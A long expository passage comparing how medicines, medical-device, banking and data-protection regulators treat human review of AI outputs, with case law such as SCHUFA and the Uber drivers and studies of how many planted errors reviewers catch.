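Software that meets all four conditions is not subject to the requirements for devices, which can include FDA clearance or approval before sale. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the conditions. The agency revised it on 6 January and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January.

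The FDA recommends that, to satisfy the fourth condition, the developer identify the intended users and patients and the information the software needs. The developer should also explain in plain language how it built the algorithm, what data it relied on, and how the algorithm performed in validation studies. With each of the software's recommendations, the professional should see the relevant facts about the patient and whether any data are missing or corrupted.

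The professional also needs time to review the basis for the advice. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the condition, because its user is unlikely to have that time. The FDA points out that automation bias can make people follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the software did not prompt them, and that urgency makes the bias worse.

Two similar products, one for cancer and one for depression, show most clearly what the FDA means by a reviewable basis. Each uses a patient's diagnosis and demographic details to search a database of clinical studies and produce a ranked list of approved treatments. The cancer product identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, and shows which studies best match the patient. The depression product doesn't make the full reports available or show which studies match. The FDA considers the depression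 product a device, but considers the cancer product exempt if it meets the other three conditions. Users of both have enough time and training, but only users of the cancer product have the material they need for a review.

A large training set does not solve this problem. In another example, a developer trained software on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites to suggest follow-up options after a mammogram. The FDA still treats the software as a device. The doctor cannot tell which information it took from the patient's record, whether the developer kept the test data separate from the training data, or which variables led to the recommendation.

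The 2026 revision is more permissive in one respect. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* notes that the FDA now more readily accepts software that gives a single recommendation. Where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce the requirements for devices. One example is a tool that drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings, with a specific diagnostic recommendation, for a professional to revise and complete. This spares doctors artificial lists of alternatives, but it may make independent review harder, because a list reminds the reader that other answers exist. However, the National Law Review points to new wording under which the FDA considers time pressure and the level of automation when it judges whether a professional can review the advice.

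The exemption depends on whether a professional *can* review the basis for the advice. The FDA does not require evidence that professionals actually do so, though it says some developers may need to test whether their design lets users review the basis as intended. The cancer product therefore does not become a device if a doctor never opens the studies it cites.

The FDA and PIC/S also make opposite assumptions about testing. PIC/S wrote its clauses on human review for firms that have reduced their testing of a model. The FDA wants the professional to have the results of validation studies, because it considers them part of the information a reviewer needs. For example, an investigator who knows that the deviation tool often misses reports from the packaging site can search that site's archive by hand. This points to a difficulty with the PIC/S approach, because if the firm has done little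 testing, more errors are likely to reach the investigator, who also has less idea where to look for them.

### The UK workshop on errors in generated text

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has published a more doubtful view of reviewers. Its AI Airlock programme uses real products to explore how to regulate AI in medical devices. In February 2025, it brought together clinicians, regulators, researchers and companies to discuss hallucinations, plausible but false statements in a model's output. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* records their views and is not formal policy.

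The participants warned that even experienced reviewers may miss such errors, and that checking for them can take a lot of work. They recommended combining automated and human checks, and observed that current risk frameworks omit how well users can detect hallucinations. In the FDA's stock management example, the manufacturer likewise lowers the risk rating without estimating how often the check would fail.

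Some participants proposed sorting uses of language models into three zones. The "no-go" zone would contain uses too dangerous without human oversight. The "caution" zone would contain uses that require close supervision, such as clinical documentation and summarisation, and the "safe" zone would contain administrative support. By analogy, the deviation tool would belong in the caution zone, even though PIC/S's draft might class it as non-critical.

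The workshop's case study shows how preventing one kind of error can produce another. SmartGuideline answers clinicians' questions from a curated collection of UK clinical guidance, cites its sources, and does not answer when it cannot find the relevant information. Its developer compared it with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, and people reviewed all the answers.

| | SmartGuideline | GPT-4o |
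|---|---|---|
| Answers tested | 333 | 80 |
| Major hallucinations | 0 | 6 (7.5%) |
| Omissions | 35 (10.5%) | 0 |

A major hallucination was one that could have affected a clinical decision. An omission was a response stating that the tool lacked enough information when the information was there. Finding no major hallucinations in 333 answers is a good result, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about 0.9%. The report attributes the omissions to the strict safeguards against hallucination, and the developer later worked to reduce the omissions.

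Withholding an answer is the closest a language tool comes to the "undecided" result in clause 9.2. In this test, the tool sent roughly one question in ten back to the clinician unnecessarily, but the clinician at least knew to look elsewhere. The participants were more worried about users not knowing that important information may be missing, such as when the deviation tool overlooks an earlier report.

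They also discussed answers that are true but fall outside the tool's intended scope or sources, because the model has drawn on its general knowledge. The deviation tool might correctly state that a worn seal can lengthen a drying step, although none of the firm's reports mentions a seal. An investigator who checks only whether the statement is true will accept it, so the investigator also has to check which report it came from.

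The participants wanted manufacturers to disclose how often their products hallucinate or omit information. They also suggested setting acceptable hallucination rates before approval and monitoring them afterwards. These figures would help a reviewer decide where to look, but they describe only the tool, so a firm would still have to find out how many of the remaining errors its own staff notice.

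### Agreement on responsibility, disagreement on terms

The European and American agencies agree on general principles, which they published jointly in January 2026. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) covers AI that generates or analyses evidence at any stage of a medicine's life, including manufacturing. The first of the ten principles is "human-centric by design", which the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *FDA and EMA jointly issue guiding principles of good AI practice* summarises as alignment with human and ethical values. The next three are a risk-based approach, adherence to relevant standards, and a clear context of use. *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, by the law firm McGuireWoods, notes that the principles are high-level and are not formal guidance. The two agencies could accept all ten and still disagree about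 whether a language model may draft a specification.

PIC/S and the FDA both hold the firm responsible for what it does with a tool's output, and both generally expect more scrutiny as the risk rises. They differ in what a firm gains from human review. Under draft Annex 22, human review can justify less testing of a model. In an American device factory it can lower a risk rating, and in clinical software it can help keep a product outside device regulation. Neither body has set a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. The "no decrease" clause would set one indirectly, but only for a firm that has measured its old process.

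The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) has considered human oversight in pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects. It published its final report, *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), after a public consultation. One example in the report's appendices, according to the slides for CIOMS's *AI in pharmacovigilance*, is a generative tool that summarises a large store of unstructured safety documents, much like the deviation tool. CIOMS's *Draft report for Public Consultation* (2025) discusses how to assess AI with a human in the loop in its chapter on validity and robustness, alongside performance evaluation and reproducibility. That placement is sensible because whether the reviewer and the tool work well together is a question of performance as well as responsibility.

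The working group wanted the extent and nature of oversight to depend on risk, according to a news report by RAPS, a society for regulatory affairs professionals. The group also expected companies to rely less on teams of drug safety professionals as AI takes over some of their tasks. If so, companies will need to keep enough people who still have the knowledge to review that work.

The CIOMS draft's definitions, which RAPS quotes, could confuse a firm that reads several of these documents. The draft used "human-on-the-loop" for a system that makes a decision by itself "or otherwise returns a result that is checked by a human". That could cover an investigator who checks each summary before using it, but PIC/S, like Baum and Laux, would call this arrangement human-in-the-loop. A firm's procedure should therefore state whether an output can take effect before someone has checked it, and what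 that person must compare it with, rather than rely on either label.

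## What bank supervisors accept

Banks were managing unreliable models long before they had language models. Bank supervisors also want competent people to question what a model produces, but the review these supervisors developed examines the model itself, whereas the reviewer in draft Annex 22 checks its outputs. Generative tools don't fit either kind of review well, and supervisors have responded in different ways.

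### Effective challenge

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, the risk of harm from decisions based on models. A central expectation was "effective challenge", in which informed and independent people test a model critically. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced the 2011 text in April 2026, retains the idea. The challengers need the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

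Having a person sign off on every output is a poor substitute for effective challenge, because each kind of review finds errors that the other misses. Validators of a model that estimates how likely a borrower is to default examine its theory and data, test it on loans that its developers did not use, and later compare its predictions with the defaults that occurred. A loan officer who uses the estimate to approve one application does none of this. If the model understates the risk of every self-employed borrower, each application may look reasonable to the officer, but comparing a thousand predictions with their outcomes should reveal the fault. The officer may notice a typing error in one applicant's income, which the validators would never see.

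The American agencies say that validation generally comes before first use, but accept that an urgent business need may force a bank to start using a model earlier. This exception comes close to the European bargain. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them, and choose suitable controls. The agencies give two examples of controls, which are limiting the model's use and monitoring its performance more closely. A bank could also check every output, but the agencies do not suggest this. They also assume that the bank will finish the validation, whereas draft Annex 22 would let a medicines firm rely on its reviewer indefinitely.

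When a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, the agencies also recommend that banks compare its outputs with real outcomes to find out how good that judgement was. The same reasoning applies to a reviewer whose judgement is used in place of testing.

### The US guidance of April 2026

The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued the new guidance on 17 April 2026. It replaces the 2011 guidance, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models banks use against money laundering, and the OCC withdrew its examination booklet on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. IBM Promontory's *Decoding the New Supervisory Guidance for Model Risk Management* concludes that the agencies largely kept the old principles but gave less detail. The agencies expect the guidance to matter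 most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance does not cover generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The only reason the agencies give is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". A tool that drafts text would not fit the guidance well anyway, because the agencies define a model as a method that turns data into "quantitative estimates". The guidance still covers machine-learning models that are neither generative nor agentic.

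This exclusion does not restrict use, unlike the one in draft Annex 22. A bank may use generative AI but has to work out its own controls.

The agencies still say that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, even for models within its scope, but they may act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies left generative AI out because it changes too fast for a fixed framework, and not necessarily because governance does not apply to it. That reading fits the text but does little to help a bank decide how much control is enough. In April the agencies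 were still planning to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

A bank can voluntarily apply effective challenge to a language model, and the guidance offers some help with the practical obstacles. Vendors often withhold their code and data, but the agencies still expect banks to validate purchased models and compare the models' outputs with outcomes. When a model's theory is hard to evaluate, the agencies suggest comparing the model with others. A bank could make both comparisons for a language model, but only if it can define a wrong output.

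### Doubts in London and at the FSB

In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, questioned human-in-the-loop review as a way to govern generative AI. As Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, they thought overseeing individual outputs was not enough. They wanted firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms did before they used AI.

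The Bank of England had already heard similar doubts from industry at three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025, described in its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). Several participants said that traditional validation could not continue in its current form as generative and agentic systems spread, because it depends on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs. Participants also thought that agentic AI made it harder to keep a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. The firms have a financial interest in these views, because checking fewer outputs saves them money.

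Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, has since made part of the same argument publicly, at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 29 June. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, described AI capabilities as growing at an accelerating rate. According to Computer Weekly, she said that relying on a human in the loop for every action of an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated governance and accountability might be necessary. Her objection was about agents that trade or buy things, which may act too often for anyone to approve each step. It applies less to a tool that drafts a few documents a day, where the better objection is that a reviewer who sees one document at a time can miss a pattern, as the quality team in Bhandari's case did.

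The proposal to make someone responsible for the whole process works if that person also gets test results and has the power to stop the tool, which is the job of a process owner. An executive who answers for the process but receives only the number of approved outputs is no better placed to find errors than a reviewer who has no time to read.

The written position of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) is milder than the May remarks. Its consultation report of 10 June, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), keeps human approval of every decision as one of several forms of oversight. The FSB considers it suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, as in approving a health insurance claim. Other forms include having a person step in only when the system's confidence is low, limiting its autonomy, shutting it down, and letting customers appeal.

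For oversight to be meaningful, the FSB says, people must have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene":

- **Ability** means that staff can assess the outputs and understand what the system can and cannot do. The FSB wants their training to match the stage at which they work.
- **Authority** depends on clear responsibilities. Firms should document who is responsible at each stage, and give monitoring after launch to people who did not design or develop the system.
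- **Incentive** means that the firm rewards careful review, for example through performance measures based on the quality of reviewers' decisions.

The last of these goes beyond effective challenge, which relies on independence to keep people objective. The employee who signs an output usually works for the department that wants it finished, so independence is hard to arrange and incentives matter more. If the department counts only completed cases, it rewards reviewers for reading less of each one.

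The FSB also wants firms to record when people override the AI, look for patterns in those decisions, and investigate reviewers who approve everything unchanged. When tests give poor results, the FSB allows more intensive human oversight as a compensating control, but notes that such controls often last only until the firm deals with the underlying problem.

The final version came out on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the final version contains 12 voluntary practices, including human oversight in proportion to an application's risk, complexity and autonomy. The FSB also identifies loss of staff skills as a risk, which matters especially for review because an analyst who no longer writes reports may become worse at judging them.

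### Canada and Singapore

Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), will regulate AI under its general rules on models. These rules, Guideline E-23, take effect on 1 May 2027 and include AI methods in their definition of a model. Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, reported in July that banks and insurers had less than a year to show how their AI makes decisions. Under E-23, an institution keeps an inventory of its models, rates their risk, and has people independent of the developers review them. These requirements are close to effective challenge and give most of the work to specialists who understand models.

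In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed separate guidelines for AI, covering generative AI and agents. Institutions would rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on the AI, then apply testing, monitoring, human oversight and other controls in proportion to that rating. The rating for reliance resembles "model influence" in the FDA's two-factor test.

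OSFI emphasises the independent reviewer, who has to know how the model works and where it fails, be able to challenge its approval, and record the findings. MAS gives more prominence to the person who oversees the AI in use, who needs to know the subject of the output, be able to reject it, and record any rejection. An institution that uses a language model for important work would be wise to have both reviewers.

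### A suspicious-transaction report

Suppose a bank's monitoring software flags an account that received 23 cash deposits in six weeks, each just below the amount that triggers an automatic report. The money then went to two companies abroad. An analyst investigates and decides to file a suspicious-transaction report with the authorities. A language model drafts the report's narrative, which explains what happened and why it looks suspicious, and the analyst corrects and signs it.

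The draft might say that the customer was evading tax when nothing in the file supports this. The analyst can catch that error by looking for the source of each statement. The draft might also leave out the second company, which appears in a report the bank filed last year. The authorities might then fail to connect the two cases, even if every statement in the draft is true. The analyst is more likely to notice the omission if they list the transfers and search earlier reports before reading the draft.

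The table shows what a supervisor would probably ask under each approach, judging by its general expectations.

| Approach | About the drafting tool | About the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies | Which of the bank's own policies cover the tool, and why did it choose these controls? | Do the signed reports comply with anti-money-laundering law? |
| Bank of England and FSB officials | Who is responsible for the process from alert to filing, and what do the test results show? | Does the analyst have the ability, authority and incentive to reject a draft? |
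| OSFI | What is the tool's risk rating, and what did the independent reviewers find? | Does the analyst know the tool's limits and keep to its approved use? |
| MAS, as proposed | How much does the bank rely on the tool, and do its controls match that rating? | Is the analyst's check strong enough for that level of reliance? |

In the United States, if the monitoring software uses a statistical model to choose accounts, the April guidance and its principle of effective challenge apply to that model. The guidance does not cover the language model that turns the findings into prose. A bank that validated only the statistical model could therefore send the authorities a well-chosen case with a misleading account of the facts.

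Checking narratives against outcomes is also difficult because a bank often never learns whether a suspicion was correct, whereas a lender eventually learns which borrowers default. The law also generally forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report, so the customer cannot point out a mistake. The Financial Stability Board recommends benchmarking when there are too few outcomes to test against. The bank could do this by having a second analyst write narratives for some files without seeing the drafts. Comparing the two versions would show which facts the tool and the first analyst had both missed.

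The bank should also keep each draft and the signed version, so that it can see what the analyst changed. If 2% of drafts contain an error, even a perfect reviewer has about a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) of approving 50 drafts in a row unchanged, so such a run doesn't show whether the analyst read them.

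## What the law requires in decisions about people

Human review affects how much evidence a firm needs about a tool in medicines and banking, but in data protection law it can also determine which rules apply. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions about people that a computer makes on its own, and an organisation can avoid the restriction by having a person take part. This gives organisations a reason to appoint a reviewer even if the reviewer never finds an error. Courts and regulators have therefore had to decide when a person's part in a decision is real.

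### The switch in Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is the usual example. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated the article as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

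An organisation that relies on contract or consent to justify an automated decision must let the person affected give their own account, contest the result and have a human look at the case. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards. The person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

If someone takes a real part in the decision, Article 22 and its safeguards do not apply. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that most AI deployments probably fall outside the article for this reason. The GDPR's general principles of fairness and accuracy still cover all processing of personal data, so the paper goes too far in suggesting that the people affected have no GDPR protection. But a loan applicant rejected by an officer after a quick look at a score may have weaker rights than one rejected by the computer alone.

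The deviation tool usually falls outside Article 22 because a summary of equipment faults is not a decision about an individual. That could change if a manager used the tool to find the operators with the most deviations and disciplined them on that basis.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA's scores estimate how likely someone is to repay, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

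The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU held that a credit agency makes an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when it automatically produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". The word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation, and SCHUFA produced that result automatically. As for the score's effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

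The judges were also worried about a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation, because it would have decided nothing. The lender could not give her one either, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

After this judgment, an organisation cannot rely on calling an output preparatory or on having an employee sign the final letter. But the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's findings of fact and did not specify how strongly a lender must draw on a score before the score itself counts as an automated decision. A high rate of agreement with the scores does not, on its own, show how much staff relied on them. Suppose a bank's loan officers refuse 990 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. They may be copying the score, or they may have reached the same answer from the income and debts in each file. Baum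 and Laux draw a similar distinction between a person who forms a judgement independently of a system and one who forms it through the system. The bank could learn more by having officers decide a sample of applications before they see the scores.

### The Uber drivers

How well a particular reviewer had done the job was at issue in drivers' case against Uber at the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, but not in the SCHUFA case. Uber had deactivated the drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without any personal contact, and they lost a significant part of their income, according to WageIndicator's summary in *April 2023*. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm note, adds that Uber called the deactivations final, with no possibility of reactivation.

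On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's argument that it had humans in the loop, finding on the facts that their reviews were only a symbolic act (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023). It also refused to let Uber use trade secrecy to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions. According to the drivers' union, ADCU, Uber had to disclose the factors behind each decision and their general weighting, in enough detail for a driver to challenge it (*Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*). The penalties came from a later ruling, in which a lower court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers.

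The lack of contact with the person affected seems important. Suppose software flags a driver for taking long detours to raise fares, when the main road was closed. The driver could have explained this in one message, but a reviewer who sees only the trip data will probably agree with the software, even with full authority to overrule it.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations, the second-largest fine under the GDPR. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French authority that received the original complaint, describes temporary blocks for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent blocks for low customer ratings. Uber is appealing and maintains that people take part in these decisions today, according to the consultant Hennis (2026) in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*. The Uber decision is less useful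 than the 2023 ruling to someone designing a review, because the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" and so did not have to decide how good a review must be.

### The UK rules since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, whose safeguards have applied since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.

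The UK restricts solely automated decisions less than the EU does. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describing a shift from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". An organisation may generally automate a significant decision if it informs the person, hears their side, offers human intervention and lets them contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. An organisation also may not automate a significant decision on the legal basis of a "recognised legitimate interest", one of a set of pre-approved public-interest purposes.

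A British lender can therefore automate its decisions openly and review only those that applicants challenge, instead of nominally reviewing every one. If it receives 10,000 applications a month, reviewing each for five minutes would take about 833 hours. If it automates the decisions and 2% of applicants ask for a review, it can spend half an hour on each of those 200 cases, or 100 hours in total. This gives a much better review to applicants who challenge a refusal, but none to those who don't know they can. In the EU, the lender could do this only under one of the exceptions in Article 22.

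The Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the outcome. An official who approves everything unread would satisfy that test, but should fail the general test for everyone else. The general test may change, because ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on which kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

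### What makes involvement meaningful

The ICO gives its criteria in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), its guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). It published the guidance as a draft on 31 March and plans to use it in a statutory code of practice.

The reviewer needs the authority to change the result and must use it before the organisation applies the decision. Formal authority may not be enough, because in 2019 the ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

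The reviewer must also consider the relevant data and factors behind the decision. For example, the ICO counts it as meaningful involvement when an HR manager reviews an automated clock's records before warning an employee about lateness. This seems too generous. If the clock runs six minutes fast, a manager who checks only its records will confirm the error every time. The manager needs another source, such as the employee's own account. The ICO is stricter about reviews after someone challenges an automated decision. It expects the reviewer to see the original facts and consider any new evidence the person provides (*What are the ADM safeguards?*, 2026).

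Competence means that the reviewer understands the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. A loan officer using a credit score might need to know that the model was trained on data from few self-employed borrowers and tends to score them too low.

The ICO's list, which it describes as non-exhaustive, doesn't mention time. Hennis includes it, along with the standing to disagree in front of a manager. Time is easy to check. A reviewer with 300 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 90 seconds for each, which may be enough to compare two dates but isn't enough to read a file.

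The reviewer has to meet these criteria in every decision. The ICO considers occasional spot checks insufficient because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. A process owner's sampling of past decisions is useful, but the rules still apply to the decisions left unchecked.

Hennis also suggests that reviewers should depart from the system often enough to prove that they can. This is a risky test because it rewards reviewers for overruling correct outputs. The ICO took a better approach in 2019. It wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who both routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, because their decisions may then count as solely automated. A reviewer who nearly always agrees can provide that evidence by keeping notes of what they checked.

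Many organisations probably fall short of what the law requires. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that they implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO said a greater range of safeguards would have to apply in recruitment than its evidence suggested were in place.

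### A duty to ask how the tool works

An official can meet all of these criteria in a particular case and still know very little about whether the tool deserves trust. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that English public law already deals with this problem. The argument concerns public authorities and matters most when a person is meaningfully involved in the decision, because the Article 22C safeguards do not apply then.

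A public decision-maker must ask the right question and make reasonable inquiries to answer it. This duty was established in a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the new school year. The education minister thought this unreasonable in the time available, partly because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, and ordered the council to carry out the previous plan to abolish selection. Lord Diplock found that the minister had not taken reasonable steps to learn whether the council could select pupils tolerably well without the teachers' help.

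Huq would extend those inquiries beyond the facts of the case to whether the AI system is suitable and reliable, at least where its recommendation materially influences the decision. If a housing officer relies heavily on a tool that ranks applicants by need, the council should know what data the tool was trained on and how well it performed in tests. *AI in local decision-making*, a note by the law firm Browne Jacobson, similarly warns that a council may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain the origin, relevance or quality of key inputs.

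However, the duty would be hard to enforce. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide how much to inquire. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made, even if further inquiries would have been sensible. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, has suggested that courts review decisions more closely where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the more officials rely on a tool, the more central information about it becomes to a rational decision. That is plausible, but the cases behind this view did not involve AI, and an authority with a sparse test report from its vendor might well meet the standard.

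The duty is at least practical to meet. The authority could have specialists test the tool once and tell housing officers what they found, so the officers should not each have to study machine learning. Banks similarly separate model validation from the approval of individual loans.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers the tool as well as the reviewer, but only for high-risk systems. These include systems for credit scoring and recruitment, unless the Article 6(3) exemption applies. Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and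 stop the system.

They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly where a system gives information or recommendations for a human decision. The Act mentions this bias by name, which is unusual in legislation, but the requirement is modest. A provider might try to satisfy it with a warning on the screen or a page in the manual. The article does not require anyone to measure whether reviewers who have read the warning catch more errors.

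Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody explains exactly how to do this or who the person should be. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

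Complying with the AI Act does not guarantee compliance with the GDPR. Baum and Laux note that Article 22 of the GDPR is widely read as calling for an approver, whereas they see oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act as a monitor's role. A bank could therefore employ a well-trained overseer who watches a scoring system and can shut it down, and still make solely automated decisions about most applicants. One person can hold both roles, but Baum and Laux treat this as a problem the design has to address. A loan officer who approves each case and also oversees the process is partly overseeing their own work.

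The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the high-risk duties had been postponed. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

### Green's objection

All of these rules assume that a suitable person in the right position can oversee an algorithm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued from the evidence that people generally cannot do what the policies require. He wrote, in a passage quoted by Wilson and colleagues, that the policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that oversight works.

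Green thinks this makes the policies harmful as well as ineffective, because the promise of oversight makes a bad tool easier to adopt and its owner harder to hold responsible. Suppose critics show that a benefits agency's fraud tool often accuses innocent people. The agency can answer that an official checks every accusation, and keep using the tool. When an innocent claimant loses their income, the official who signed the decision takes the blame, even though the agency chose the tool and set the official's workload.

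Green's remedy reverses the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Defenders of human review can reply that an organisation can test its reviewers on cases with known errors, monitor them afterwards, and withdraw the tool if they miss too many. If the reviewers do well, their measured success on that task outweighs a general doubt that people can do the job. People are also likely to do better when they have information the system lacked. For example, a reviewer who has heard from the Uber driver about the closed road doesn't need to be more capable than the software to correct it.

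But making this reply means accepting much of Green's case, because Green asked for evidence that oversight works. The reply also goes further than the law requires. The ICO's criteria and Article 26 concern the reviewer's position, training and conduct, so a reviewer could meet them and still miss half of the wrong outputs. Green's objection therefore still applies to an organisation that does only the legal minimum.

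Testing also doesn't address the other half of Green's proposal, which concerns whether a tool should be used in the first place. Even if a council showed that its social workers catch 95% of the errors in a tool that scores families for the risk of child neglect, parents could still reasonably object to the council scoring families at all.

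## How many errors reviewers catch

Green asked for evidence that human oversight works. The most direct evidence is the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers notice. Researchers usually measure it by planting known errors among the items reviewers check and counting how many they find. In the tests closest to the deviation tool, professionals who checked AI-written text found between a quarter and a half of the errors. Experienced radiologists who proofread short reports did much better.

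Nearly all of these tests come from medicine. Apparently no published experiment has tested whether professionals catch planted errors in AI-written deviation reports, drug safety summaries, audit papers or legal briefs. Studies of AI coding tools mostly measure speed or the quality of the finished code. A firm outside medicine therefore has to judge how closely its own review resembles a doctor's.

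### Doctors checking AI-written text

In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors answered patients' messages with the help of AI drafts. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors. Between 13 and 15 doctors missed the errors in each of these drafts, and only one doctor addressed the errors in all four. The doctors sent more than a third of the faulty drafts without editing them.

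*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI checkers for clinical notes, reports that doctors caught factual errors about a quarter to a third of the time, and omissions at a similar rate. The similarity is surprising because omissions should be harder to notice, but four faulty drafts are too few to rule out a difference.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested omissions more closely. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the study, read medical documents alongside AI summaries and highlighted important sentences that the summaries had left out. In the 38 reviews they did without software help, they found 50.4% of the omissions and took about 11 minutes per document. Their individual rates varied widely, at 70%, 63% and 20%.

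The clinicians also edited the summaries, but this reduced the omission rate by only about 12 percentage points, according to an automated check. A reviewer who notices an omission may decide that the missing information isn't worth adding, or may not get round to adding it. A firm that wants to know what its review achieves should therefore count the errors in the corrected text as well as those the reviewer marked.

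Radiologists have done better in proofreading tests. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 radiologists 100 emergency reports, half with planted errors such as "right" for "left" or "fracture" for "no fracture". *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an earlier test by Gertz and colleagues that used 200 reports with similar errors.

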